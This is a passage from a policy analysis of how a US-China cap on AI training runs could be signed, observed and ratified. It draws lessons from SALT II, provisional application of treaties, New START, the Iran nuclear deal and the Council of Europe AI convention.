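A congressional-executive agreement might not save even that much time. In 1972 the Senate consented to the ABM Treaty on 3 August, but Congress did not finish approving the SALT I Interim Agreement until late September. This is only one comparison, and Senator Jackson's amendment partly explains the difference, but it shows that approval by both houses can take longer than Senate consent to a treaty with strong support.

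No American procedure can speed up approval in another country. The Senate consented to the Open Skies Treaty in August 1993, 17 months after signature. Russia and Belarus did not ratify it until May 2001, and their delay accounts for most of the 117 months between signature and entry into force. For an AI cap, China's procedures would matter as much as the choice between a Senate treaty and an executive agreement.

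The stronger reason to avoid the Senate is the risk of an extremely long wait, as Hathaway's count of pending treaties suggests. A president signing a treaty cannot know whether the Senate will approve it quickly, as it did the ABM Treaty in ten weeks, or never vote on it, as happened with SALT II. An executive agreement would reduce this risk but would help much less if the two governments were still arguing about the text.

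### The Council of Europe's AI convention

One binding international treaty on AI already exists but is not yet in force. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, adopted it in May 2024 and opened it for signature on 5 September that year. In late October 2026, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, in the Dutch government's Treaty Database, listed 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain, Japan and the European Union, but not China. Only the European Union had ratified the treaty, on 15 May 2026.

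The convention needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe members. It then enters into force on the first day of the month following a three-month waiting period, according to *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, on Kris Yotam's wiki. Only the European Union, which is not a Council member, had ratified it, so the convention still needed four more ratifications, including three from members. Even if all four had arrived at the beginning of December 2026, it would not have entered into force until April 2027, almost 31 months after it opened for signature. That is close to the median for the twelve arms control agreements.

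CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024) describes the convention as a treaty to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when people use AI systems. The convention also covers the design and development of these systems, and calls for governments to consider the risks. But its entry into force would not limit the development of frontier models, because a government could meet those obligations by, for example, protecting people from unfair automated decisions while its companies trained ever larger models.

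The convention also lets governments either apply its principles directly to private companies or address the risks by other appropriate measures. Norway and the European Union chose to apply the principles directly, while Ukraine chose other measures.

China did not help negotiate the convention, so the negotiations could not have settled a cap between the two leading AI powers. Many countries also have few binding rules for AI developers at home. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined twenty jurisdictions that do not host a frontier developer and found that, outside the European Union, none legally required developers to have their models evaluated. A treaty that capped training would require much more of governments than most of these domestic rules do.

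### Ten months of AI progress

New START is one of the faster treaties on the list, but it still took ten months to go from signature to entry into force, and AI can change a great deal in that time. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether AI models can reason their way through unfamiliar environments. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, it reported in *ARC-AGI-3* that the leading models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). This is only one test, and progress on others may be slower. But if the United States and China had signed a cap in March and ratified it as quickly as New START, it would not have entered into force until January 2027.

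## SALT II: limits observed for years without ratification

A cap that takes ten months to enter into force could still work during the wait if both governments observed it from the day they signed. One precedent is SALT II, a nuclear treaty that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in June 1979. Neither country ratified it, but both kept largely within its numerical limits until November 1986, eleven months after it would have expired.

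### What the treaty limited

SALT II was meant to replace the SALT I Interim Agreement. It gave both countries the same ceilings, as Senator Jackson had demanded in 1972. The broadest ceiling covered all long-range missile launchers and heavy bombers. Lower ceilings within it covered missiles with several warheads that could hit separate targets, and bombers with long-range cruise missiles.

The ceilings below come from the treaty text in the American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*. The first row's force totals are sums of the data the two governments agreed on at signature, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduces. The other force figures come from a May 1986 statement by President Reagan (Reagan Library, 1986).

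| What the ceiling covered | Ceiling | US forces, 1979 | Soviet forces, 1979 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All long-range launchers and heavy bombers | 2,400, then 2,250 from January 1981 | 2,284 | 2,504 |
| Multiple-warhead missile launchers plus bombers with long-range cruise missiles | 1,320 | – | – |
| Multiple-warhead missile launchers | 1,200 | about 1,050 | about 750 |
| Land-based multiple-warhead missile launchers | 820 | 550 | about 600 |

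SALT II barred both countries from building more fixed launchers for land-based missiles and allowed each to deploy only one new type of land-based missile. Its terms for verification and withdrawal were much like those of the Interim Agreement, and neither country could deliberately hide weapons from the other's satellites. The treaty was to run until the end of 1985.

Most of the ceilings left room to grow. The one large cut fell on the Soviet Union, which had 254 launchers and bombers more than the final total allowed. (Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks II (SALT II)* puts the cut at roughly 270 and American forces below the limit. The agreed data put them 34 above it, perhaps because the treaty also counted bombers in storage.)

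### From the talks to the Senate

Talks began in November 1972. Two years later, at Vladivostok, President Ford and Brezhnev agreed on the figures of 2,400 and 1,320, according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*. President Carter proposed much deeper cuts in March 1977, and the Soviet Union refused. In the spring of 1979, Time's *Starting the campaign for a new U.S.-Soviet arms pact* reported that the last disputes were about coded signals in missile tests and how much a missile could change before it counted as a new type. Carter and Brezhnev signed the treaty in Vienna on 18 June, 79 months after the talks began.

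The Senate Armed Services Committee held hearings from July to October. In August a dispute over a Soviet brigade in Cuba became public. The brigade had been there since the time of the Cuban Missile Crisis and had nothing to do with the treaty, but the dispute delayed the hearings and made senators less confident that American intelligence would notice Soviet cheating. The Foreign Relations Committee approved the treaty by 9 votes to 6 in November. After Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in late December, Carter asked the Senate majority leader, Robert Byrd, on 3 January 1980 to delay the debate. The treaty stayed on the Senate's calendar but never came to a vote.

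### Whether Afghanistan killed the treaty

SALT II seemed short of votes even before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, which many accounts blame for the failure to ratify it. Carter himself said in WGBH's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Jimmy Carter, 1987* (1987) that the invasion made ratification "certainly impossible at that time", which is a fair description of January 1980.

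In November 1978 Madeleine Albright, then on the National Security Council staff, warned that the White House had to win over 20 of the 24 undecided senators. The following spring Alan Cranston, the Senate majority whip, counted 40 senators strongly in favour, 10 leaning that way, 20 undecided, 10 probably against and 20 firmly opposed. To reach two thirds, Carter needed all 10 who were leaning his way and 17 of the 20 undecided. The committee's 9 to 6 vote was also one short of two thirds.

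Byrd endorsed the treaty in October, but a Senate source still called the result "too close to call" (Guidry, 1979, *SALT Survives Tough Test, Picks Up Support of Byrd*). *Arms Pact Outlook Called Dim Anyway* (Mohr, 1980) reported that informal polls of uncommitted senators had shown a serious possibility of defeat even before the crises in Iran and Afghanistan. Rowny, a general who opposed the treaty and had resigned from the American delegation just before the signing, put support at about 55 votes and thought the treaty had been "dead in the water" for months.

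*The Ratification Premium*, by Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, makes the best case that the treaty could have passed. It argues that a president whom senators regard as soft on defence can still win approval for an arms treaty, but has to make larger concessions, usually by spending on weapons the treaty doesn't cover. Carter's most important target was Sam Nunn, a Georgia Democrat whom other senators trusted on military questions. Nunn wanted the defence budget to grow by at least 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation. Carter had asked for 3 percent, but on 12 December he announced about 4 percent.

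That did not fully satisfy Nunn, who joined 18 other senators five days later in a letter about America's declining military position. Carter (1979) replied in *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty Letter to 19 Members of the Senate* that he was confident they could find common ground. If all 19 had voted against the treaty, 15 more votes would have defeated it. But they were still bargaining, and Kreps and colleagues note that Nunn was reportedly leaning towards ratification. They also cite the political scientist Dan Caldwell, who believes the Senate would have approved the treaty if it had voted in the second half of August, though this can't be verified.

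The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan probably ended SALT II's chances of ratification, which were already poor but not hopeless. Delay had already hurt the treaty. The Washington Post's *Senate SALT Debate Not Seen Likely to Begin This Year* (1979) reported on 2 December that the debate would slip into the election year, which both supporters and opponents expected to help the opponents.

A president who wanted 67 votes for an AI cap might have to make similar concessions. Senators could ask for a large increase in spending on military AI, for example, which would offset some of the restraint the cap was supposed to bring.

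### Seven years of informal observance

The United States and the Soviet Union each pledged to observe SALT II's limits as long as the other did. In effect, they made two political commitments and used the treaty's text to define them. A signatory's duty not to defeat a treaty's purpose only partly explains why they observed the limits, because one missile launcher above a ceiling of 1,200 would hardly have defeated the purpose of SALT II.

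Reagan had campaigned against the treaty. *Letter to Ronald Reagan from James A. McClure, Malcolm Wallop, Steve Symms*, written by three conservative senators, quotes his argument of May 1980 that observing the terms before ratification would violate the 1961 arms control law. The same law might prevent a president from capping military AI alone. Whether or not the law forbade observing SALT II, Reagan announced in 1982, on the eve of the START talks, that the United States would not undercut it or the expired Interim Agreement as long as the Soviet Union showed equal restraint.

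Staying within the limits eventually required the United States to give up older weapons, because new Trident submarines were entering service and the treaty counted their missile tubes from the start of sea trials. In June 1985 Reagan decided to dismantle an older missile submarine, the USS Sam Rayburn. He also said that future decisions would depend on Soviet behaviour, and Moscow accused the United States of "crawling" out of the treaty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Say U.S. Tries to Wreck Arms Accords*.

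The administration accused the Soviet Union of several violations. It said that the SS-25 missile was a forbidden second new type and that Soviet encryption of test signals impeded verification. (A third charge, about a radar at Krasnoyarsk, concerned the ABM Treaty.) The Soviet Union answered that the SS-25 was a permitted update of an older missile. New types and encryption were the two subjects that negotiators had found hardest to settle in 1979, so their compromises may have left too much room for argument. The Senate Intelligence Committee had predicted in 1979 that the Soviet Union would push any ambiguity as far as it could.

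On 27 May 1986 Reagan announced that the United States would no longer base its forces on the SALT limits. He planned to exceed one of them, the ceiling of 1,320, late that year by equipping a 131st B-52 bomber with cruise missiles without retiring anything in exchange. The State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 227*, the secret order behind the announcement, gives almost the same reasons as the public statement, which makes it less likely that the charges of Soviet violations were only a public excuse. It also directed the Defense Department to preserve options for withholding American test data.

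The bomber became operational on 28 November. The Los Angeles Times article *57 Senators Urge Reagan to Return to Limits of SALT II* reports that 47 Democrats and 10 Republicans then signed a letter asking Reagan to return to the limits. The signers were a majority of the Senate, which had never approved the limits, but their letter had no legal force.

### Restraint or coincidence

On a hopeful reading, a signed but unratified treaty restrained two hostile governments for more than seven years. The limits survived the invasion of Afghanistan, the election of a president who had called the treaty "fatally flawed", and three changes of Soviet leader. The United States dismantled a submarine to stay within them. By Reagan's account, Soviet forces grew to within a few launchers of the ceilings of 820 and 1,200. They apparently stopped there, and Soviet planners are unlikely to have chosen almost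 exactly those numbers without the treaty.

Sceptics can argue that the limits held only while neither side wanted to exceed them. The Soviet Union could add about 450 multiple-warhead missile launchers before reaching the limit of 1,200. In 1979 the United States had no plans for more than 550 land-based launchers of this type. The ceilings began to constrain the United States in 1985, and it exceeded one of them 17 months later.

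Reagan (1986), in *Letter to Congressional Leaders Transmitting a Report*, supports the sceptics on different grounds. His administration judged that without SALT II the Soviet Union would not necessarily expand its forces much beyond the growth already expected, because they were large enough for any reasonable military purpose. This judgement suited Reagan, who had just abandoned the limits. In 1979 Carter's defence secretary, Harold Brown, had made the opposite prediction, which suited his own administration equally well. He said that both sides would build more without the treaty, and that the treaty would save the United States $30 billion over a decade.

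Soviet and American force plans would be the best evidence for deciding between the two readings. The treaty restrained Moscow if planners there cancelled launchers or retired them early because of a ceiling, but not if they never intended to build more. A second test is what happened after the United States left. When the two governments exchanged data for START I in 1990, the Soviet Union still had fewer than 820 land-based multiple-warhead launchers. That favours the sceptics, although by then Gorbachev wanted to reduce military spending and was negotiating deeper cuts.

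The sceptical reading seems closer to the truth about the overall size of the forces. But the ceilings probably affected marginal decisions, such as when to retire an old submarine, and each side could use them to judge the other.

Ratification might not have made the limits last longer, since the treaty would have expired at the end of 1985. It would mainly have obliged the Soviet Union to remove the 254 launchers and bombers it had above the treaty's limit. The first deadlines for dismantling weapons ran from the treaty's entry into force, so the Soviet Union never had a legal duty to make that cut. An informal promise not to exceed a level is easier to keep than one to give up existing weapons.

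### What carries over to a training cap

A cap of 10^27 operations per training run would resemble the SALT II limits that were easier to observe, if no developer had yet planned a run that large. Both governments could sign it, leave it unratified and, at first, observe it without changing any developer's plans. The SALT II ceilings took about six years to force the United States to dismantle a submarine it might otherwise have kept, because submarines and missiles take years to build. Developers could reach a training cap much sooner.

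Each government could deposit its developers' plans for large training runs before signing, to help show whether an AI cap was restraining them. If a developer later cancelled or shrank one of those runs, the cap would have had an effect. Without such a record, a year of full compliance might mean only that no developer had yet wanted to train a model above the cap.

SALT II also limited launchers rather than the warheads they carried. Reagan complained that the number of Soviet ballistic missile warheads had grown from about 7,000 to more than 9,000 since 1979 without breaking the launcher ceilings. (His August letter gave the starting figure as about 5,000.) A training cap would have the same weakness, because better training methods would allow more capable models under the same cap.

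Violations would probably be more dangerous under an AI cap than under SALT II. A secret training run could be decisive, whereas a 131st bomber made little difference to forces with thousands of warheads, and Reagan announced it six months ahead. The two governments could also see most of what SALT II limited. White House (1979) cited the Senate Intelligence Committee's finding that the treaty improved American monitoring, partly because the Soviet Union would have been free to conceal more without it. An unratified AI cap would need a similar promise not to hide data centres, which both governments would have to keep from the day they signed.

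Reagan could also keep the United States within SALT II's limits by giving orders to the armed forces, which is how Bush carried out his 1991 nuclear initiative, but such orders would not bind private AI developers.

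## Provisional application and interim deals as bridges to a treaty

The United States and the Soviet Union observed SALT II based on parallel promises that either could have withdrawn at any time. Governments can also include rules for the waiting period in the deal itself. Rydberg (2024), in *Deciphering Interim Obligations under Articles 18 and 25 of the Vienna Convention*, identifies two mechanisms in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties for the time between concluding a treaty and its entry into force. Article 18 gives every signatory a small duty, while Article 25 lets governments apply a treaty provisionally, which can bind them to much more.

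### What a signatory already owes

The Article 18 duty not to defeat a treaty's "object and purpose" is narrower than it sounds. *Treaty Signature* (Bradley, 2011) traces it to a 1935 Harvard research project. Under the project's version, a signatory did not yet have to perform the treaty, but in some circumstances it should not make performance impossible or harder. One of the project's examples is a state that promises to deliver a forest's products and then destroys the forest. Bradley concludes that the duty prohibits acts that would substantially reduce a signatory's ability to comply later, or the other side's ability to benefit.

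Manfred Lachs, a Polish jurist who helped draft the convention, thought that a state would breach the duty if it signed a treaty to reduce armed forces and then increased its own. His example supports the view that a state would also breach the duty if it signed a cap on AI training and then rushed through large training runs before the cap took effect, but almost no state practice shows how far the duty extends.

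A state can end its Article 18 duty by announcing that it will not join the treaty, as the United States did by letter in 2002 for the treaty that created the International Criminal Court. Galbraith records in *President Trump “Unsigns” Arms Trade Treaty* that President Trump later "unsigned" that treaty too. The Reagan administration told the Soviet Union in 1982 that it considered SALT II dead, so Article 18 probably played no part in its later observance of the treaty's limits.

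A Senate defeat may not end the duty created by signing a treaty. After the Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1999, President Clinton said that his signature still bound the United States. Trent Lott, the Republican majority leader, said the vote had ended that obligation.

### How provisional application works

Under Article 25 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, governments can apply all or part of a treaty before it enters into force if the treaty provides for this or they agree to it in some other way. They can start at signature, on a fixed date or when one government notifies the others. The *Guide to Provisional Application of Treaties* (2021), by the UN's International Law Commission, an expert body on international law, explains that provisions applied this way are legally binding unless the governments agree otherwise. A government that breaks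 them is responsible for the breach and cannot use its domestic law as an excuse.

Provisional application is easier to leave than a treaty in force. It ends when the treaty enters into force, or when a government tells the others it does not intend to join. The International Law Commission chose not to add a default notice period, so a government could sometimes give notice and stop the same day. This would be dangerous for an AI cap, because a developer could have a large training run ready to start. The agreement should set its own notice period, preferably longer than the roughly 100 days such a run might take.

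Syria used provisional application in 2013 to start work on destroying its chemical weapons. On 12 September, three weeks after a chemical attack near Damascus, Syria notified the United Nations that it intended to apply the Chemical Weapons Convention provisionally. It formally joined two days later, but the convention did not enter into force for Syria until 14 October. The UN Security Council's *Letter dated 27 September 2013 from the Secretary-General* (2013) reproduces the resulting plan. Syria handed over details of its weapons and facilities on 19 September. On 27 September the organisation that administers the convention ordered inspections to begin by 1 October and required Syria to destroy its production equipment by 1 November.

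This saved about two weeks, and the circumstances were unusual. The United States had threatened air strikes, Washington and Moscow had agreed on a plan, and a trained inspectorate already existed. An AI deal would probably have none of these advantages. Speed also did not guarantee compliance, since international investigators held Syria responsible for a sarin attack in 2017.

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe is a better example of a bridge between rivals. Twenty-two states signed it in November 1990 to limit tanks, artillery, aircraft and other heavy weapons, but the break-up of the Soviet Union delayed ratification. In July 1992 the parties agreed to apply the whole treaty provisionally for up to 120 days from 17 July, so inspections could begin that summer. The treaty entered into force on 9 November. However, the US Senate had already consented in November 1991, so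 President George H. W. Bush did not have to decide how much of the treaty he could apply without the Senate's consent.

### The Yukos awards

Russia's experience with the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects foreign investment in energy, shows how binding provisional application can be. Russia signed the treaty in 1994 and never ratified it. The treaty required signatories to apply it provisionally, but only as far as was consistent with their own constitution, laws and regulations.

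Between 2003 and 2006 the Russian government drove the oil company Yukos into bankruptcy with enormous tax claims. Its former majority shareholders took Russia to arbitration under Article 26 of the Energy Charter Treaty, and in 2014 the tribunal awarded them more than $50 billion. Two years later a Dutch district court annulled the awards. It found that Russia had never agreed to be bound by the arbitration clause, according to the National Law Review's *Hague Court Finds Arbitration Panel Has No Jurisdiction Against Russia*.

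An appeal court reinstated the awards in 2020. It held that signatories had accepted the treaty's investment obligations immediately, within the limits of the provisional application clause, and that arbitration under Article 26 did not conflict with Russian law (Kluwer Arbitration Blog, *Revival of the Yukos Awards Against Russia*, 2020). The Dutch Supreme Court (2021) agreed that provisional application bound Russia to Article 26. The case continued over an allegation that the shareholders had committed fraud in the arbitration, until the Supreme Court rejected Russia's final appeal on 17 October 2025 (AP, 2025). With interest, Russia now owes more than $65 billion, according to OSW's *Final verdict in the ‘Yukos case’* (2025).

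The awards show that a government can owe a great deal of money under a treaty that its parliament never approved. Russia ended its provisional application in 2009, but this did not cancel claims over its earlier conduct. The case is weaker evidence that provisional application changes what a determined government does. Russia dismantled Yukos anyway, and the litigation in the Netherlands alone took more than a decade. The shareholders also had a tribunal that could hear their claim. China and the United States would have to create one for a provisional AI cap, and neither seems likely to let the other sue it.

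### What a president can start without Congress

If provisional application is binding, a president who applies a treaty before the Senate consents is in effect making an executive agreement. Each provision applied early therefore needs a basis in the president's own powers or an existing statute. Bradley (2007), in *Unratified Treaties, Domestic Politics, and the U.S. Constitution*, argues that even the Article 18 duty is in tension with the Senate's role, because the president creates it alone by signing. Applying a whole treaty provisionally would create a much larger commitment, also without the Senate's consent.

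A short duration may help justify an AI deal that the president makes alone. Some scholars think the president can make agreements alone only if they are one-time or short-term, and presidents have long made temporary arrangements that last until a fuller agreement replaces them. A six-month AI deal would fit this practice better than a five-year one, but a short term would not add to the president's limited power over private companies.

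A mistake about these powers could leave the United States bound under international law to a commitment the president could not carry out domestically. Under the commission's guide, a state can invalidate its consent to provisional application only if giving it violated a fundamental rule of the state's own law and the violation would have been obvious to other governments. China could reasonably argue that it could not be expected to know how far a president's authority over data centres extends.

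Negotiators can avoid this problem by agreeing to apply the treaty only as far as domestic law allows. The Energy Charter Treaty used that wording, and courts spent years deciding what it meant for Russia. A safer method is to list the provisions that apply from signature, as the United States and Russia did in New START.

The list took effect when the two presidents signed the treaty in April 2010. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, which the executive branch prepared for the Senate, describes the list. The two governments immediately applied the treaty's definitions, set up a joint commission to discuss compliance, and promised not to interfere with each other's monitoring satellites. Within 45 days they had to exchange diagrams of the sites that inspectors would later visit. They also had to send nine kinds of notification, covering missile launches, bomber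 movements in major exercises and the work of the commission.

The more demanding provisions, which required the two countries to reduce their forces, exchange regular data on them and admit inspectors, took effect only when the treaty entered into force ten months later. Some of the early provisions also added little, because the countries had already agreed in the late 1980s to notify each other of missile launches and major strategic exercises. The list was legally safe largely because it covered actions a president could take anyway.

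It did not close the gap left by START I, which expired on 5 December 2009 along with its inspections. The day before, Presidents Obama and Medvedev had said they would keep working together in the spirit of the old treaty, but their statement did not provide for inspections. New START inspections could begin only 60 days after the treaty entered into force, so there were no inspections for 16 months. During the gap Russia deployed a new mobile missile, the RS-24, which New START later required it to show to American inspectors.

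The 16-month gap in inspections did little visible harm because both countries had satellites, a great deal of data from START I and forces that changed slowly. A gap that long would be enough time for several secret AI training runs.

### The 2013 freeze with Iran

New START's early provisions improved information but set no limits. By contrast, the Joint Plan of Action, which Iran and six major powers agreed on 24 November 2013, froze much of Iran's nuclear programme while talks on a final text continued.

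On 20 January 2014, Iran stopped enriching uranium above 5% and began diluting or converting its stock of uranium enriched to 20%, which was closer to weapons grade. It also limited work on its centrifuges and on a reactor at Arak, and gave inspectors daily access to its enrichment plants. In return, the other governments suspended some sanctions and released $4.2 billion of Iran's frozen money in instalments. The plan was a political commitment that described these steps as "voluntary measures", so Obama did not need a vote in Congress. He could carry out the American part with waivers that sanctions laws already allowed.

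The freeze was meant to last six months, but the parties extended it until they reached a fuller agreement in July 2015. Iran broadly kept to it throughout. This is the best precedent for an interim AI freeze because it restrained an active and valuable programme before the parties knew whether they would reach a permanent agreement.

Two features of the plan would be difficult to copy. International inspectors were already working in Iran, whereas nobody inspects Chinese or American data centres. Either side could also stop the bargain at any instalment, so neither risked much at once. Washington could try something similar by releasing export licences for AI chips in stages, but it could not take back chips already sold, which would help China train larger models if the freeze collapsed.

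### A two-stage AI agreement

A two-stage AI deal could combine the New START method for information with the Iranian method for the limit. The information provisions would bind both governments from signature. The freeze would begin as a political commitment, because the president probably lacks the authority to impose a binding freeze on private developers. The 1961 arms control law might also forbid a binding freeze that covered the armed forces.

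| Part of the deal | From signature | After approval in both countries |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions | Binding rules for counting operations, including later training of a finished model | The same rules |
| Joint commission | Binding; meets at either side's request | Also handles disputes about inspections |
| Notice of large training runs | Binding for government runs; for private runs, only as far as existing law or developers' consent allows | Binding for all runs |
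| Data on large data centres | One exchange within 45 days | Regular updates |
| Monitoring | Binding promise not to interfere with satellites or conceal large sites | Inspections inside data centres |
| Limit on training | Political commitment to a freeze at current levels | Binding cap of 10^27 operations, with penalties for developers |

"Current levels" needs a definition. If each country froze at its own largest training run, the one that was behind would have to stay behind, the kind of inequality Senator Jackson attacked in SALT I. A common ceiling at the largest run either country had completed would be easier to accept, but the leading country would have to disclose the size of that run.

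The first stage could last 12 months, with one possible six-month extension. Each government would submit the full agreement for domestic approval within 90 days of signature. A government would also have to give at least 120 days' notice before leaving the first stage. This notice period would be binding for the information provisions but only a political promise for the freeze.

Even this modest first stage has a serious weakness, because it asks the United States and China to freeze training before either can inspect the other's data centres. A 12-month limit reduces the risk from secret runs, since training methods would have less time to improve enough to make small, easily hidden sites dangerous. The freeze would also depend on private developers keeping promises that the president could not yet enforce.

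### Whether a bridge removes the pressure to ratify

Opponents of a treaty could tell the Senate that the limits were already working and that there was no hurry to approve the treaty. The leaders could also lose interest after announcing a success.

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) supports this objection. Governments negotiated it in 1947 as a temporary step towards an International Trade Organization, and the first governments began applying it provisionally on 1 January 1948. They had to follow many of its rules only as far as their existing legislation allowed. The US Congress never approved the planned organisation, and President Truman stopped seeking its approval in 1950. The original GATT never formally entered into force, and its members were still applying it provisionally when the World Trade Organization replaced it in 1995.

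Setting a deadline for provisional application does not always lead states to ratify. The United States signed a 1994 agreement on seabed mining and applied it provisionally. Its provisional membership of the body that regulates the mining expired in 1998, and the Senate has still not approved the agreement. The commission's guide also mentions commodity agreements that never entered into force, although the parties kept extending their provisional application.

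Other interim arrangements ended quickly. The trade agreement between Britain and the European Union applied provisionally for four months in 2021, including an extension. Parts of New START applied provisionally for ten months, and the Senate approved the treaty by 71 votes to 26 after more than 20 hearings, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2016). The difference may be partly that GATT gave its members most of the trade benefits they wanted at once, while New START held back inspections. The treaty's supporters could therefore tell senators that no American would inspect a Russian missile base until they voted.

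An AI deal could create similar pressure by making the first stage stricter than the second. If the largest run so far had used 5 × 10^26 operations, a freeze at that level would set the limit at half the final cap of 10^27. Developers that wanted to train larger models would then have a reason to lobby either for ratification or for letting the freeze expire, which would need no votes. This approach would therefore work only if both governments feared an unrestricted race more than the cap.

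GATT also shows that an agreement can achieve a great deal without formally entering into force. Its members cut tariffs through successive rounds of talks, and traders could see at the border whether a government was charging the tariffs it had agreed to. An AI freeze would be much harder to check without the inspections planned for the second stage.

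## The Iran nuclear deal and what followed it

Pressure for a fuller agreement continued after the 2013 freeze with Iran. On 14 July 2015, Iran, the United States, China, Russia, Britain, France and Germany announced the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, usually called the Iran nuclear deal. Its main limits were to last 10 or 15 years. President Trump withdrew the United States after less than three years, and by 2026 the United States and Iran were at war.

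### What Iran promised

The deal mainly restricted enrichment, in which centrifuges increase the share of uranium atoms that can sustain a chain reaction. Most power stations use uranium enriched to between 3 and 5%, and bombs generally need about 90%.

| | Before the deal | Limit | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed centrifuges | about 19,000 | 6,104, of which 5,060 could enrich uranium | 10 years |
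| Highest enrichment | 20% until the 2013 freeze | 3.67% | 15 years |
| Stock of enriched uranium | about 10,000 kg | 300 kg | 15 years |

Iran also removed the core of its reactor at Arak, which could have produced plutonium for bombs. Inspectors could monitor its enrichment plants continuously, and a procedure would settle disputes about access to other sites within 24 days. American officials estimated that Iran would need at least a year to produce enough uranium for one bomb, instead of two or three months. In return, the other governments lifted many of their sanctions in January 2016, after inspectors confirmed Iran's first steps.

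### A political commitment and a UN resolution

The State Department told Congress in November 2015 that the deal was neither a treaty nor an executive agreement, and that nobody had signed it. It argued that the deal's success would depend on inspections and the threat of renewed sanctions, not on legal status. Politics probably mattered at least as much in the choice of a political commitment. Republicans held 54 of the 100 Senate seats, which helps explain Kerry's remark that a treaty could no longer pass. Obama did not need a new law either, because he could waive American sanctions as he had for the 2013 freeze.

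The UN Security Council gave the deal some legal weight through Resolution 2231, adopted unanimously on 20 July 2015. The resolution set the terms for ending earlier UN sanctions on Iran, and those terms bound every UN member. But it only "called upon" governments to support the deal itself, which lawyers usually read as encouragement, so it did not clearly oblige the United States to keep waiving its own sanctions.

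The resolution also contained a procedure known as snapback. Any participant in the deal could complain to the Security Council that another had seriously failed to meet its commitments. The old UN sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote. Russia and China therefore could not block the return of sanctions if Britain or France complained.

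The United States and China could not easily copy this snapback mechanism for an AI cap. Sanctions can snap back only if the Security Council has already imposed them, and each country could veto any sanctions against itself.

### The senators' letter and the review act

In March 2015, four months before the deal, 47 Republican senators sent an open letter to Iran's leaders. They warned that they would regard any deal without congressional approval as a mere executive agreement, which the next president could revoke "with the stroke of a pen". Iran's foreign minister, Mohammad Javad Zarif, replied that revoking it would violate international law. He would have had a good argument if the deal had been binding and had no exit clause, but the deal Iran accepted was not binding. The senators were right that the next president could leave the deal. Their letter also made leaving more likely, because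 a future Republican president now knew that most of the party's senators would probably support it.

Congress then gave itself a formal role by passing the Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act, 98 to 1 in the Senate and 400 to 25 in the House. Obama signed it in May. The act requires the president to send Congress any nuclear agreement with Iran within five days and gives Congress 30 days to vote on a resolution of disapproval, according to Roll Call's *Congress must review Iran agreement, senators say* (2026). Congress had 60 days in 2015 because the deal arrived shortly before the August recess. During the review, the president cannot ease statutory sanctions.

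The act covers political commitments as well as binding agreements. Senator Bob Corker, one of its main architects, said it took "power back from the president", as Jonas and Davidson recount in a law review article. But Obama could veto a resolution of disapproval, so he needed only 34 senators to keep the deal, whereas he would have needed 67 to approve a treaty.

On 10 September 2015, 42 senators sided with President Obama and blocked a resolution disapproving the Iran nuclear deal. The other 58 voted to end debate, two short of the 60 needed, so the resolution never reached a final vote. The next day, the House voted 269 to 162 against a separate resolution approving the deal, but this had no legal effect. The deal went ahead although majorities in both houses opposed it.

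Congress could pass a similar act for AI agreements. If written to cover political commitments, it would guarantee members the text of them, including any that rested on the Defense Department's authority. But it would not create support for an agreement. The Iran act also gave the deal's opponents regular chances to attack it, because the president had to certify every 90 days that Iran was complying and that the sanctions relief was still justified.

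### The American withdrawal

The International Atomic Energy Agency repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the main limits, except that it twice slightly exceeded the limit on heavy water, a material used in some reactors. Trump certified the deal twice in 2017 but refused in October. He complained that the limits expired too soon, that the sanctions relief was too generous and that the deal did not cover Iran's missiles.

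Trump's refusal gave Congress 60 days to restore sanctions under a fast-track procedure. Republicans controlled both houses, yet Congress let the deadline pass. Some opponents of the deal may have been less eager to end it once it was working, but Trump withdrew on 8 May 2018, a few days before some of the sanctions waivers were due for renewal. He did so despite Iran's compliance, according to the Arms Control Association's *Assessing the Islamabad MOU and the U.S.-Iran Nuclear Negotiations* (2026).

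Iran stayed within the main limits for another year while European governments tried to preserve some of its trade. In July 2019 it exceeded the 300 kg limit on its enriched uranium stockpile and then the 3.67% limit on enrichment. By April 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%. In June 2025 it had more than 440 kg at that level, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further.

Leaving the deal also weakened the American claim to use the snapback procedure. When the Trump administration tried to restore UN sanctions in August 2020, it argued that Resolution 2231 still listed the United States as a participant. Thirteen of the Security Council's 15 members rejected the attempt.

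President Biden's administration began talks on restoring the deal in April 2021. Iran wanted a guarantee, which the 2015 deal had lacked, that no later president would withdraw again. American officials said they could not legally give one. The talks failed for several reasons.

Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Britain, France and Germany triggered the snapback on 28 August, according to Just Security's *Iran Nuclear Deal (JCPOA)*, and the UN sanctions returned in late September. The snapback procedure would have expired on 18 October. Iran, Russia and China called its use invalid. The binding part of the arrangement had lasted ten years and worked roughly as its drafters intended, but by then it could only punish Iran for exceeding the limits, because the United States had already withdrawn the sanctions relief it gave in exchange for them.

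### The Islamabad memorandum

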